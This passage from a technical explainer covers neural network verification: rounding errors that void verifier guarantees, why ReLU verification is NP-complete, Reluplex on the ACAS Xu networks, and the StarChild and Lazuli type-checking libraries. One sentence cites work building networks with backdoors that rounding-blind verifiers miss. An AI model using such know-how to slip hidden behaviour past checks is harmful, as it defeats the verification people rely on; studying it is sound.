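3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of that image, without leaving the ball, until rounding errors change the predicted class.

For each of the five implementations, they found misclassified images in balls where the verifier had claimed there were none. The implementations round differently, so each needed its own search. In one test, they changed a single pixel by less than a millionth. The scores fluctuated irregularly although no ReLU changed phase, so the cause was rounding.

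The first step deliberately removes nearly all of the safety margin, so these results don't show how often an ordinary image is affected. But Jia and Rinard proved that such borderline inputs exist for every continuous network that is robust for at least one input and does not always predict the same class. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples for unaltered test images, inside the radius certified as safe for them. The attack is easier if the attacker can also choose the network. Cordeiro and colleagues cite Zombori and others, who built networks with hidden backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding.

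Some of the error comes from the verifier. MIPVerify's underlying solver calculates in floating point. According to Jia and Rinard, every SMT solver then used for neural networks did the same for speed. Z3 avoids this source of error by calculating with exact fractions. A verifier can also use directed rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that the exact value always lies between them. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* counts PyRAT among the few verifiers that do this. PyRAT's version for graphics cards loses the guarantee because PyTorch does not let it control the rounding direction.

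Exact fractions and directed rounding don't change how the network itself runs, but a margin in the type can cover the network's own rounding error. For StarChild's neuron near (1, 0), rounding the constants and every step of the weighted sum in single precision shifts the sum by less than 0.01. The program's sum is therefore below −1.99, and its sigmoid is below 0.121. Both the mathematical neuron and the program satisfy a type that requires an output of at most 0.13, but neither satisfies the README's type, which requires exactly 0.

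### What changes when a model is exported

Calculating such a margin for a large network requires knowing the order of its operations, since (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can round differently. Most specialised verifiers read the network from a file in ONNX, a standard exchange format that doesn't fix this order. Cordeiro and colleagues list other details that affect the result. The software may choose a different convolution algorithm from one run to the next, or merge neighbouring layers for speed. It may also subtract a constant from all scores before softmax, which makes no difference over the real numbers but changes the rounding. These differences mean that a verifier's counterexample may also fail to appear when the actual program runs.

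Integer networks avoid part of this problem, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers stay within range. But converting a trained network to integers changes its weights, so the proof must cover the converted version. The proof also needs other methods, such as integer programming or a theory of fixed-length binary numbers.

Exporting a network can also change what it computes, so the verifier may prove a true theorem about a different network from the one intended. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes exporters that record the operations of a single run. If a network uses one layer for bright images and another for dark ones, and the recorded run used a bright image, the exported file may lack the layer for dark images. A different convention for padding the edges of an image can also go unnoticed, because all the tensor sizes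 still match.

TorchLean is a Lean library that keeps a single definition of the network. That definition can be used with real numbers for a mathematical proof, single-precision numbers for running the network, or intervals for computing bounds. Lean checks the results of outside verifiers against this definition before accepting them. But on graphics cards the fast code runs outside Lean, and George and colleagues do not claim to have verified it.

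Importing a Keras model with StarChild's script also converts it, and the library changes any sigmoids in the model. A margin can cover rounding and a substitute with a known error, but not a missing branch or wrong padding, because these can change the output by any amount. Running the original and converted networks on the same inputs would catch many such mistakes, but only those that affect the outputs for the tested inputs.

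## Why solving time can grow exponentially

A solver can take far too long to answer even a short, exact query about a ReLU network, because each ReLU adds a choice between two linear functions and the solver may have to try many combinations of these choices.

### A ReLU as two linear cases

Suppose a ReLU receives the weighted sum z and returns h. The statement h = ReLU(z) then means

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0)

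The ReLU is active in the case on the left and inactive in the case on the right, and both cases contain only linear conditions. To give this choice to general-purpose solvers, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used the "if, then, else" operator of SMT-LIB:

```
(assert (= h (ite (>= z 0) z 0)))
```

An SMT solver divides the work on such a formula between a SAT solver and an arithmetic solver. The SAT solver handles the "and", "or" and "not", and treats z ≥ 0 as a statement that is either true or false, without interpreting the arithmetic. If it sets z ≥ 0 to true, the ReLU is active and h = z joins the list of conditions. The arithmetic solver then checks whether any real numbers satisfy all the conditions chosen so far.

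The arithmetic solver does this with the simplex method. It starts from trial values, such as 0 for every variable, and looks for a variable outside its permitted range. It then changes other variables, within their own ranges, to bring that one back. It repeats this until every variable is in range, in which case the trial values are a solution, or until one cannot be brought back, in which case the conditions contradict each other.

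After a contradiction, the SAT solver records which choices caused it and avoids that combination from then on. This can let it undo several choices at once. In an example from Katz and colleagues, a solver has made eight nested choices when it discovers a contradiction that the fifth had already caused, so it can undo the last three immediately. The SAT solver and the theory solver alternate until they find a combination that works ("sat") or none is left ("unsat").

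### Two ReLUs and four combinations

The following network has one input and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For positive x, the first term is x and the second is 0. For negative x, the first is 0 and the second is −x. The output y is therefore the absolute value of x. The claim to prove is that y is at most 1 whenever x lies between −1 and 1:

f : {x : ℝ | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1} → {y : ℝ | y ≤ 1}

The solver searches for a counterexample, an x in this range with y > 1. Each of the two ReLUs has two phases, so there are four combinations.

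| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Possible x | y | Can y exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | x = 0 | x + (−x) = 0 | No |
| Active | Inactive | x > 0 | x | No, because x ≤ 1 |
| Inactive | Active | x < 0 | −x | No, because x ≥ −1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | None | None | No |

A solver can prove the claim without trying all four cases. Suppose it first makes both ReLUs active. Then y = 0, which contradicts y > 1. It switches ReLU(−x) to inactive and gets y = x, which is at most 1, another contradiction. ReLU(x) must therefore be inactive, which makes x negative and −x positive, so ReLU(−x) must be active. This leaves y = −x, which is also at most 1, and the solver returns "unsat" after three contradictions.

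Checking interval bounds takes much less computation, since it tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x. Each ReLU then returns a value between 0 and 1, and their sum y lies between 0 and 2. This proves y ≤ 2 but not y ≤ 1. For y to be 2, both ReLU terms would have to be 1, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. The interval calculation includes this impossible case because it treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on x.

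Splitting on the sign of x solves this problem. If x ≥ 0, then −x lies between −1 and 0, so ReLU(−x) is 0 and the interval for y shrinks to between 0 and 1. If x < 0, then ReLU(x) is 0 instead, and y has the same bounds. Interval bounds therefore prove the claim with two cases instead of four, because fixing one ReLU's phase also fixes the other's.

### The argument for exponential time

The usual argument that verification takes exponential time has three premises:

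1. A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ phase patterns, which are combinations of one phase per ReLU.
2. A solver may have to visit a large share of these patterns.
3. Verification is NP-complete, so a fundamentally faster method probably doesn't exist.

Each additional ReLU doubles the number of patterns. Two ReLUs have 4 patterns, ten have 1,024, and the digit classifier's 128 hidden ReLUs have about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Checking all of the classifier's patterns at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

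Whether a solver has to visit many of them depends on how it reasons. Katz and colleagues report that solvers given each ReLU as an "or" do show the exponential growth in practice, which limits this approach to very small networks. A larger version of the example above shows how it can happen. Take n inputs, each between −1 and 1, and let the network add up their absolute values:

y = |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|

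This network needs 2n ReLUs, and the claim is now that y ≤ n. Each input can be positive or negative independently of the others, so at least 2ⁿ phase patterns can occur. To contradict y > n, the solver must fix at least one phase in every pair of ReLUs. If it leaves a pair undecided, interval bounds allow that pair to contribute 2, so y could still exceed n. Each contradiction therefore rules out only one combination of signs, and the solver needs at least 2ⁿ contradictions, or 1,048,576 for 20 inputs.

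A person would prove |xᵢ| ≤ 1 separately for each of the 20 inputs, with two cases each, and add up the results, which takes 40 cases in total. The solver misses this proof because it can only combine conditions already in the formula, and the formula doesn't include the fact that each pair contributes at most 1. A programmer could supply this fact by making the absolute value a separate function, with a refinement type that guarantees a result of at most 1. The type checker would prove it once and use it 20 times. But trained networks can rarely be split into independent parts like this, since each hidden neuron typically mixes all the inputs.

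### Why verification is NP-complete

In the 3-SAT problem, one has to decide whether some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables makes a formula like this one true:

(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)

Each bracket, or clause, in a 3-SAT formula joins three variables or their negations with "or". It is quick to check whether a given choice of true or false for each variable makes the formula true, but nobody knows a quick way to find such a choice in general. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP.

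Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any 3-SAT formula into a ReLU network:

1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. "Not A" becomes 1 − a.
3. A clause with parts p, q and r becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r). This is 0 if all three parts are 0. If at least one part is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the result is exactly 1, no matter how many parts are true.
4. The output adds up the results for all clauses. With m clauses, it equals m only if every clause is true.

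A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output can reach m would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

This construction has a gap, because a network's inputs can be fractions. No truth value of A satisfies both clauses of (A or A or A) and (not A or not A or not A), but a = 0.5 turns each clause into 1 − ReLU(1 − 1.5) = 1, so the output still reaches 2. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude fractions by adding neurons that compute ReLU(t − a) + ReLU(a − 1 + t) for a very small t, and requiring the result to lie between 0 and t. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) pointed out that this doesn't work. At a = 0.5 the result is 0, which the requirement allows.

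Their replacement requires ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½) to equal ½. This sum is the absolute value of a − ½, so only a = 0 and a = 1 satisfy the requirement. The sum is the two-ReLU network from above with its input shifted by ½, and the proof is valid with this replacement.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the proof that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample as the solution to check, without showing that it can always have a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use the phases instead. Once every phase is known, only a linear problem remains, which can be solved in polynomial time. The hardness therefore comes entirely from the phases, and verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however large the linear part of the network becomes.

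Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It also remains NP-hard when every weight and bias is zero, a fixed positive value or a fixed negative value.

These results concern finding a counterexample, which anyone can then check by running the network on it. Proving robustness adds a further difficulty because the proof must show that no counterexample exists, and there is no known way to give every true robustness claim a short proof.

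### What NP-completeness implies about running time

A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). NP-completeness therefore does not prove that exponential time is unavoidable, though people often think it does.

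The exponential time hypothesis, the stronger claim that 3-SAT needs exponential time, is false. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs of this in October 2026. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for n variables has an exponent of roughly n · log log n / √(log n). This exponent eventually grows more slowly than n, so the running time is less than exponential but still more than polynomial.

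The algorithm makes no difference to practical solvers. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far too many for any computer to store. The time it saves may also disappear when one translates a network into a 3-SAT formula, since the formula can need many variables for the digits of each weight. However, one can no longer use the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) to show that verification must take exponential time.

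Faster linear programming would not remove the exponential factor either. Total time is roughly the number of cases multiplied by the time per case, and each case is a linear problem that polynomial-time methods can already solve. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* describes a strongly polynomial algorithm that OpenAI released in November 2026, but this algorithm could affect only the time per case. If a solver goes through all 2ⁿ cases, solving each linear problem 1,000 times faster would let it handle only about ten more ReLUs in the same time, because ten ReLUs multiply the number of cases by 1,024.

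### Phase patterns that cannot occur

Many of the 2ⁿ patterns may be impossible. For ten ReLUs in one layer with two inputs, at most 56 of the 1,024 patterns can occur. Each ReLU changes phase along a straight line in the plane of inputs, where its weighted sum is 0. The first line cuts the plane into two regions. The second crosses the first at most once, so it passes through at most two regions and cuts each of them in two. In general, the k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines and adds at most k regions, which gives

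1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 10 = 56

Each ReLU's phase is constant within a region, so ten ReLUs have at most 56 phase patterns. A solver can find them by fixing the phase of one ReLU at a time and dropping every contradictory partial pattern, which requires solving at most 350 linear problems.

With more inputs, more patterns are possible. For n ReLUs in one layer and d inputs, the largest possible number of regions is

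1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n ReLUs. A layer of 50 ReLUs with five inputs has at most 2,369,936 regions, compared with about 10¹⁵ patterns. Within each region the layer is linear, so the next layer can cut the region in the same way. Six such layers therefore have at most about 1.8 × 10³⁸ patterns that can occur, out of 2 × 10⁹⁰. This is an enormous reduction, but the remaining number is still far too large to search completely.

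This formula doesn't lower the bound for the digit classifier, which stays at the full 2¹²⁸ because the network has more inputs (784) than hidden ReLUs (128). Counting regions helps most for networks with few inputs, such as controllers. For an image classifier, the reduction has to come from the precondition of its robustness type, which restricts the search to a small ball that many of the boundaries may not cross.

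### Phases that interval bounds settle

Interval bounds can show which neurons stay in one phase throughout the ball and so need no case split. Suppose the AND neuron used a ReLU instead of its threshold function. Near (1, 1), its weighted sum is never negative for any ε up to 0.1, so the ReLU is active throughout the ball. At ε = 0.15, the sum ranges from −0.05 to 0.25, so both phases are possible.

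The same test works for any ReLU in the first hidden layer. Its phase is settled if the weighted sum at the sample is further from 0 than ε times the total of the weights' absolute values. A smaller ε settles more phases, and each settled phase halves the number of remaining patterns.

The bounds are less precise in later layers because the calculation treats the neurons of a layer as if each could reach its extreme value independently of the others, which is also why it gave y ≤ 2 instead of y ≤ 1. The intervals therefore tend to be wider than necessary, and some phases stay open even though they can never change. Recomputing the bounds after each case split helps, because a split narrows the range of everything that depends on it.

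### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

To test how much these savings matter, Katz and colleagues used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Cordeiro and colleagues call it the oldest benchmark for neural network verification. The prototype's 45 networks together needed less than 3 megabytes and could replace a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes. Each network had five inputs, describing the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft, and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It scored five possible instructions: weak left, strong left, weak right, strong right, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. Earlier dedicated tools could verify only networks with about 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

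The Reluplex solver extends the simplex method to postpone case splits. Ordinary simplex lets a variable temporarily fall outside its range and corrects it later. Reluplex also lets a ReLU's output temporarily differ from the value its input determines.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the absolute-value network by looking for an x between 0 and 1 that gives a y between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0. It raises y to 0.5, and with it the output of ReLU(x). That ReLU's input is still 0, which doesn't match an output of 0.5, so Reluplex raises the input, and with it x, to 0.5. The input of ReLU(−x) is now −0.5, so its output of 0 is correct. Reluplex has found the solution x = 0.5 without choosing a phase for either ReLU. In the experiments, it split on a ReLU only after correcting it five times.

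"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" compares Reluplex with four SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. Each solver had four hours per query. The eight queries used two of the 45 networks, and each asked whether some input could raise a particular output to a given value.

| Solver | Queries solved | Time for each solved query |
|---|---|---|
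| Z3 | 0 of 8 | None solved |
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | None solved |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSAT | 2 of 8 | 34 and 163 minutes |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

In this comparison, Z3 received the ReLUs directly as "if, then, else" expressions rather than through a type checker, so it had no functions to unfold or boxed numbers to handle. It still solved none of the eight queries. A better translation from F* would therefore not have been enough for the 2017 version of Z3 to handle networks of this size. The queries were also easier in one respect than those from a correct robustness type, because all eight were satisfiable. A solver could stop at the first suitable input, whereas a robustness proof has to rule out every input as a counterexample.

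Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and to their use of exact arithmetic, which is usually at least ten times slower than floating point. Exact arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation, because Gurobi uses floating point and still failed on five queries. According to its logs, Gurobi was fast when a query needed no case splits but ran out of time whenever splits were required.

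Gurobi may have needed more splits than necessary because of how the query encoded each ReLU. The encoding used a variable that is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive, together with "a very large positive constant" M. Gurobi first lets this variable take fractional values, and the encoding then limits the output of a ReLU with input z only to at most (z + M)/2. For the absolute-value network, M = 1,000 gives the useless bound y ≤ 1,000. M = 1 is large enough for that network, and it gives the bound (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1, which proves y ≤ 1 without any case splits.

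Reluplex then checked ten more demanding properties, and the times varied widely even though every network had 300 ReLUs. For one network, Reluplex took 5.4 hours and 58,914 case splits to prove a property requiring a strong right turn when another aircraft is 250 to 400 feet away and approaching from the left. Checking a second property of the same network, which required "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is 12,000 to 62,000 feet away, took 50 hours and 548,496 splits. Both runs averaged about 0.33 seconds per split, and the second took nine times as long because it needed nine times as many splits. A third property, on a different network, covered nearly the whole range of inputs, and Reluplex timed out.

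Half a million splits are very few compared with 2³⁰⁰ patterns. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the updated bounds determined the states of all the others.

They also tested robustness on one of the networks, with five sample inputs and five sizes of ball. These are the results for two of the samples:

| ε | Sample 1 | Sample 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Adversarial example, 135 seconds | Robust, 14,560 seconds |
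| 0.075 | Adversarial example, 239 seconds | Robust, 4,344 seconds |
| 0.05 | Adversarial example, 24 seconds | Robust, 1,331 seconds |
| 0.025 | Robust, 609 seconds | Robust, 221 seconds |
| 0.01 | Robust, 57 seconds | Robust, 6 seconds |

For sample 5, a ball with a tenth of the radius took less than a two-thousandth of the time, as expected if smaller balls settle more phases. For sample 1, however, finding an adversarial example at ε = 0.05 took 24 seconds, while proving that none existed in the smaller ball at ε = 0.025 took 609 seconds. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic and checked its accumulated rounding error at intervals. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee that every result is correct.

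## What the F* and Liquid Haskell experiments showed

Katz and colleagues gave Z3 its queries directly in 2017, so their results concern only the solver. In StarChild and Lazuli, a type checker first reads the network and generates the query. Both libraries grew out of work at the Lab for AI and Verification, which Heriot-Watt University launched in 2019. Komendantskaya and colleagues set up the lab for master's students in AI and robotics, most of whom knew Python but had never taken a verification course. The students needed a method they could learn alongside their main subject, which helps explain why the libraries hide the solver from their users.

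### How the libraries work

In both libraries, a layer is a record containing its weights, its biases and the name of its activation function. The type `layer 2 1` describes a layer with two inputs and one output, so a matrix of the wrong size can cause a type error. A network is a chain of these layers. Both libraries accept feed-forward networks with ReLU, sigmoid and softmax activations.

In their 2020 talk, Komendantskaya and colleagues describe how to use StarChild:

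1. Train a network in Python with Keras.
2. Run a script, convert.py, that writes the network's constants into an F* file.
3. Add the robustness claim to that file as a type or an assertion.
4. Run F*, which sends the query to Z3.

Their slide for the last step reads "Type check and relax!" The script converts only some kinds of Keras model.

Both READMEs report success on all eight of their claims about an AND neuron. The slides present the robustness type for the 784-input digit classifier only as a goal, introducing it with "We want to say".

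### The Fashion-MNIST models

StarChild also comes with two models trained on Fashion MNIST. Its README names one of them, Fashion_MNIST_PCA_100_ReLU_64_Softmax_10, which takes 100 PCA features as input instead of pixels.

| Layer | Weights | Biases | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 ReLU neurons | 100 × 64 = 6,400 | 64 | 6,464 |
| 10 softmax outputs | 64 × 10 = 640 | 10 | 650 |
| Total | 7,040 | 74 | 7,114 |

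This is about a fourteenth of the digit classifier's 101,770 constants. The README adds that F* "chokes up when type checking the larger of the models", but it doesn't name either model or give the size of the smaller one.

If the model with 7,114 constants is the larger, F* failed on a network of only 74 neurons. If it is the smaller, the limit could be higher. The README uses this model to demonstrate the conversion script, which is weak evidence that it is the smaller, since a model that F* cannot check would be an odd choice for a demonstration.

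On either reading, the README reports only that type checking failed for one model. It does not report a robustness proof for an image classifier, and type checking a converted file may not involve robustness at all. In the AND example, the network's definition and the claims about it are separate pieces of code. If the converted file contains only the definition, F* failed while checking a long list of numbers and its dimensions, before Z3 had to handle any ReLU phases.

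Even checking the dimensions could be difficult for Z3. The first layer's type requires a list of 100 rows with 64 numbers each. List length is defined recursively, so Z3 needs 101 units of fuel to count the rows by unfolding the definition, unless F* computes the length itself beforehand.

Kokke and colleagues based their broader conclusion about SMT solvers on what they called initial experiments. The README is consistent with that conclusion, but type checking can fail for reasons other than the solver.

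A limit of this size would not be unusual for a general prover. According to Daggitt and colleagues, by 2025 the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside an interactive theorem prover had a few hundred neurons, or a few thousand weights.

### Four possible causes

The delay could come from F*'s own type checking, unfolding, the length of the query, or the solver's search through ReLU phases. The size of the Fashion-MNIST model allows a rough estimate of how much each would matter.

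The length of the query is the least likely cause. If each neuron has its own variable, the query contains 7,114 constants. If F* instead substituted every definition, the hidden layer would appear ten times, and the query would contain 6,464 × 10 + 650 = 65,290 constants. Z3 already handles F*'s background definitions, which are longer than this expanded query.

Unfolding is a more plausible cause, because its cost depends heavily on how the program reads its matrices. A function that goes through the lists once from beginning to end needs about one unfolding per constant. A function that looks up each weight by position has to start from the beginning every time. Reaching the number in row i and column j takes about i + j steps, which for a matrix of 100 rows and 64 columns adds up to

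64 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) + 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 64) = 323,200 + 208,000 = 531,200

steps instead of roughly 6,400. The network and the claim are the same in both cases.

The effect of the solver's search is harder to judge. The model's 64 ReLUs have 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) phase patterns, and Z3 failed on the aircraft networks, so it is reasonable to suspect the search here too. But the Fashion-MNIST model has only one hidden layer, where interval bounds identify every ReLU whose phase cannot change. If a small ball left only ten phases undetermined, at most 1,024 patterns would remain, each a small linear problem. With a larger ball, most of the 64 phases might remain undetermined.

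Softmax also complicates verification if the claim limits the scores themselves. Replacing e^z with straight pieces does not make softmax linear, because softmax still divides one variable quantity by the sum of ten. A claim that a score is at least 0.9 becomes linear only after someone multiplies both sides by that sum. Otherwise, Z3 may have to use its slower methods for non-linear arithmetic.

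The following tests on the same model would separate these causes.

| Test | What a slow result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Run F* on the converted file without any robustness claim | Checking the network's definition is already too expensive |
| Claim the correct output for one image, with ε = 0 | Unfolding or F*'s processing is slow, since all phases are fixed |
| Run Z3 alone on the query that F* generates | The delay is not in F*'s own processing |
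| Run Z3 on a hand-written query with a variable for each neuron | The solver is slow even without any unfolding |
| Increase ε in the hand-written query | The search is slow, if the time rises as more phases become open |

The test with ε = 0 is the easiest because StarChild's README already includes four claims of this kind for the AND neuron. The READMEs and the talk don't include a comparison with a hand-written query. Kokke had a tool for such a query as early as 2020, a Python library called Sapphire that verifies neural networks with Z3 directly. If Sapphire were fast on a query that F* could not finish, the solver's search would not explain F*'s failure.

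### Changing only the matrices

An experiment in Imandra, which combines a functional programming language with an automated prover, supports the suspicion about lists. *Neural Networks in Imandra* (Desmartin, Passmore and Komendantskaya, 2022) compares different ways of storing the same weights. It reports that lists of lists make verification very inefficient and that the earlier F* work had already observed this. The StarChild team therefore knew in 2020 that the data structure was part of the problem, although their abstract mentions only the solvers.

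When matrices were represented as lists, Imandra's default proof method did not terminate on robustness claims or on the aircraft networks. The method begins by unfolding recursive definitions, which these proofs don't need. *CheckINN* (Desmartin, Passmore and colleagues, 2022) explains that even reading one element of a matrix usually means unfolding several layers of recursion. Imandra's built-in SAT-based solver could not handle real numbers, so the researchers converted the weights to integers. The solver then proved robustness for small networks but failed on the aircraft networks, even after the researchers pruned them by removing the weights with the least effect.

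Next they represented each matrix as a function that takes a row and a column and returns the weight at that position, or 0 by default, so looking up a weight no longer involved recursion. Imandra's default method could then settle properties of some of the pruned networks. For the first aircraft property, it reached a result on 20 networks and timed out on 24. It still failed on the original networks, whose weights had not been pruned or rounded to integers.

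This is better evidence than the StarChild README because the network, the property and the prover stayed the same while the representation changed. It shows that a translation can prevent a proof the prover could otherwise find, and that repairing the translation was not enough for the full networks. The improvement may differ in size in F*, because Imandra unfolds functions only when this seems useful and reuses intermediate results, whereas F* leaves much of this to Z3's patterns and fuel.

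Lists are better suited to proving claims about networks of every size. Imandra proved almost automatically, with a handful of lemmas, that in any fully connected network with positive weights, larger positive inputs lead to larger outputs. The proof uses induction, which naturally follows the structure of a list. A robustness proof concerns one network of fixed size and needs no induction, so StarChild had the drawbacks of lists without needing this advantage.

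### Whether the result holds for Liquid Haskell

The specific evidence of a size limit comes from F*. The README for Lazuli, the Liquid Haskell library, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, contains the AND neuron but no image classifier, conversion script or remark about scale. The 2020 talk also shows only the route from Keras through F* to Z3. Kokke and colleagues state their conclusion about SMT solvers in general, so it applies to Liquid Haskell only to the extent that the solver causes the limit.

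If the search through ReLU phases is too slow, both languages have the same problem, because both can reduce the network to the same linear conditions and case splits for a general-purpose solver. If the slowness comes from lists or unfolding, the two could behave quite differently. Liquid Haskell's PLE needs no fuel limit, which could help with long lists, but its check before each unfolding adds many small solver queries. Lazuli marks both the layers and the network with "reflect", so all the constants also become part of Liquid Haskell's logical definitions.

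A faster Z3 would not necessarily make Liquid Haskell faster. In Domínguez and Spiwack's case study, the solver took only a small part of the time, though their programs contained hardly any arithmetic. Converting the 7,114-constant model for Lazuli and measuring the solver's share of the time would be a fairer test than comparing the two AND neurons.

### Continuous verification

The StarChild team responded to these limits by allowing the network itself to change. Komendantskaya and colleagues argue that if the proof fails for one network, a programmer may "verify and deploy a different neural network instead". They call this continuous verification. The programmer makes the network smaller, replaces its curved activation functions, retrains it and runs the verifier again, as often as necessary.

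The programmer keeps the robustness type and looks for another function that has it. In the talk, this function is a gap in the program, written ?NETWORK?, that training has to fill. Programming language researchers call this type-driven synthesis. The type alone is not enough of a target, because a network that always gives the same answer can satisfy it. Even types for samples from every class do not guarantee accuracy on new images, so someone has to measure that separately.

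Making the network smaller usually reduces its accuracy somewhat, by an amount that depends on what the programmer removes. Pruning a weight deletes one product from the formula but leaves the ReLU in place unless all its weights are pruned. Removing a neuron also removes a case split, which halves the number of phase patterns. Going from the digit classifier's 128 ReLUs to the Fashion-MNIST model's 64 divides that number by about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Compressing the input to 100 features eliminates most of the weights, but the epsilon-ball then covers changes to features instead of pixels.

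Linearisation matters less for this model because its hidden layer already uses ReLU. For a network with sigmoids in its hidden layers, linearisation requires another accuracy test and adds case splits.

Retraining takes more computation and invalidates earlier proofs. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* points out that even fine-tuning, which trains an existing network further, can invalidate them, and looks for ways to transfer parts of an old proof to the new network. Without such a method, a user who has checked balls around 10,000 images has to recheck them all. Training can include a penalty for violations of robustness, but the penalty has to match the type. Komendantskaya and Aspinall, who led the project on continuous verification, report that not all definitions of robustness can be encoded directly in training, and describe the process as "fraught with difficult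 choices and pitfalls".

Continuous verification still depends on a solver that can handle the final network. The programmer can use this method to look for a network small enough for the solver, which is useful if that network is accurate enough. According to the talk, self-driving cars process images of much higher complexity and resolution than MNIST, and a small enough network may not exist for those images.

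### Why the proof does not cover the original network

The proof applies to the network that the verifier received. Take a neuron with three inputs that outputs 1 if

0.5a + 0.5b + 0.05c − 0.9 ≥ 0

Pruning its smallest weight, 0.05, gives the familiar AND neuron, which ignores c. The two neurons agree on all eight Boolean inputs. Around the sample (1, 1, 0) with ε = 0.1, the pruned neuron is robust, because its weighted sum never falls below 0. The original is not. At (0.9, 0.9, −0.1), its sum is

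0.45 + 0.45 − 0.005 − 0.9 = −0.005

and it outputs 0. The original neuron has the robustness type only for ε up to 0.1/1.05, or about 0.095.

Here the gap is easy to calculate because the missing term can change the sum by at most 0.005 within the ball. With hidden layers, such differences can add up or switch the phases of later neurons. Transferring the proof requires a second theorem about how closely the two networks agree. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this as an equivalence property, which can require either that the networks' outputs stay numerically close or that their highest-ranked classes match. A direct proof needs a query that includes both networks, which is larger than the query the programmer wanted to avoid.

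Komendantskaya and colleagues also mention two methods that keep the original network. One reduces it to a smaller network that a verifier has proved equivalent. For example, a ReLU that is inactive throughout the permitted range contributes 0, so removing it doesn't change the network's output within that range. Each reduction needs its own proof, and a network with few redundant neurons will hardly shrink.

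The other method, over-approximation, applies the idea of enclosing a sigmoid between two lines to the whole network. The verifier calculates with a simpler set that contains every output the original network can produce. This can cause the same kind of false alarm, and making the set precise enough to remove it takes more computation.

Neither method is necessary if the programmer deploys the smaller network, as recommended in continuous verification. But the smaller network then has to perform the task by itself.

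### What became of the libraries

Kokke created the Lazuli repository in December 2019 and the StarChild repository a month later. An index of open-source software lists Lazuli's last update in November 2022 and StarChild's in March 2023. StarChild's owner archived its repository that September, which made it read-only. The StarChild README still contained the sentence about the model that F* could not check.

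By then, the project had moved to other tools. Komendantskaya and Aspinall write that it "initially" used F* and Liquid Haskell, and later produced a Z3 verifier for TensorFlow models in Python and an extension for Agda. Kokke, Atkey and Komendantskaya, three of the five people who wrote the 2020 paper, later developed Vehicle, a typed specification language that sends its queries to Marabou instead of Z3.

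## Solvers built for neural networks and languages that use them

Vehicle sends its queries to Marabou because of how solvers built for neural networks handle ReLUs. Z3 treats each ReLU as a choice between two cases, while these solvers first try to prove the claim for both cases at once, using straight lines that enclose the ReLU. They split the ReLU into its two cases only where the lines are too loose to prove the claim.

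### A triangle around each ReLU

Suppose the input z of a ReLU can lie anywhere between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Both phases are then possible. The graph of h = ReLU(z) runs along zero from z = l to z = 0 and then rises to the point (u, u). A linear relaxation replaces this bent line with the smallest triangle that contains it:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The third condition is the straight line between the two ends of the graph. All three conditions are linear and contain no "or". The triangle includes every output the ReLU can produce and some that it cannot, so any property proved for the triangle also holds for the ReLU, as with the lines around a sigmoid.

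Take the absolute-value network again, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. Interval bounds gave only y ≤ 2 and needed a case split to prove y ≤ 1. Both ReLUs have inputs between −1 and 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2 for each:

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

The two right-hand sides add up to 1, which proves y ≤ 1 without a split. Unlike interval bounds, the lines record how each term depends on x, so x cancels in the sum.

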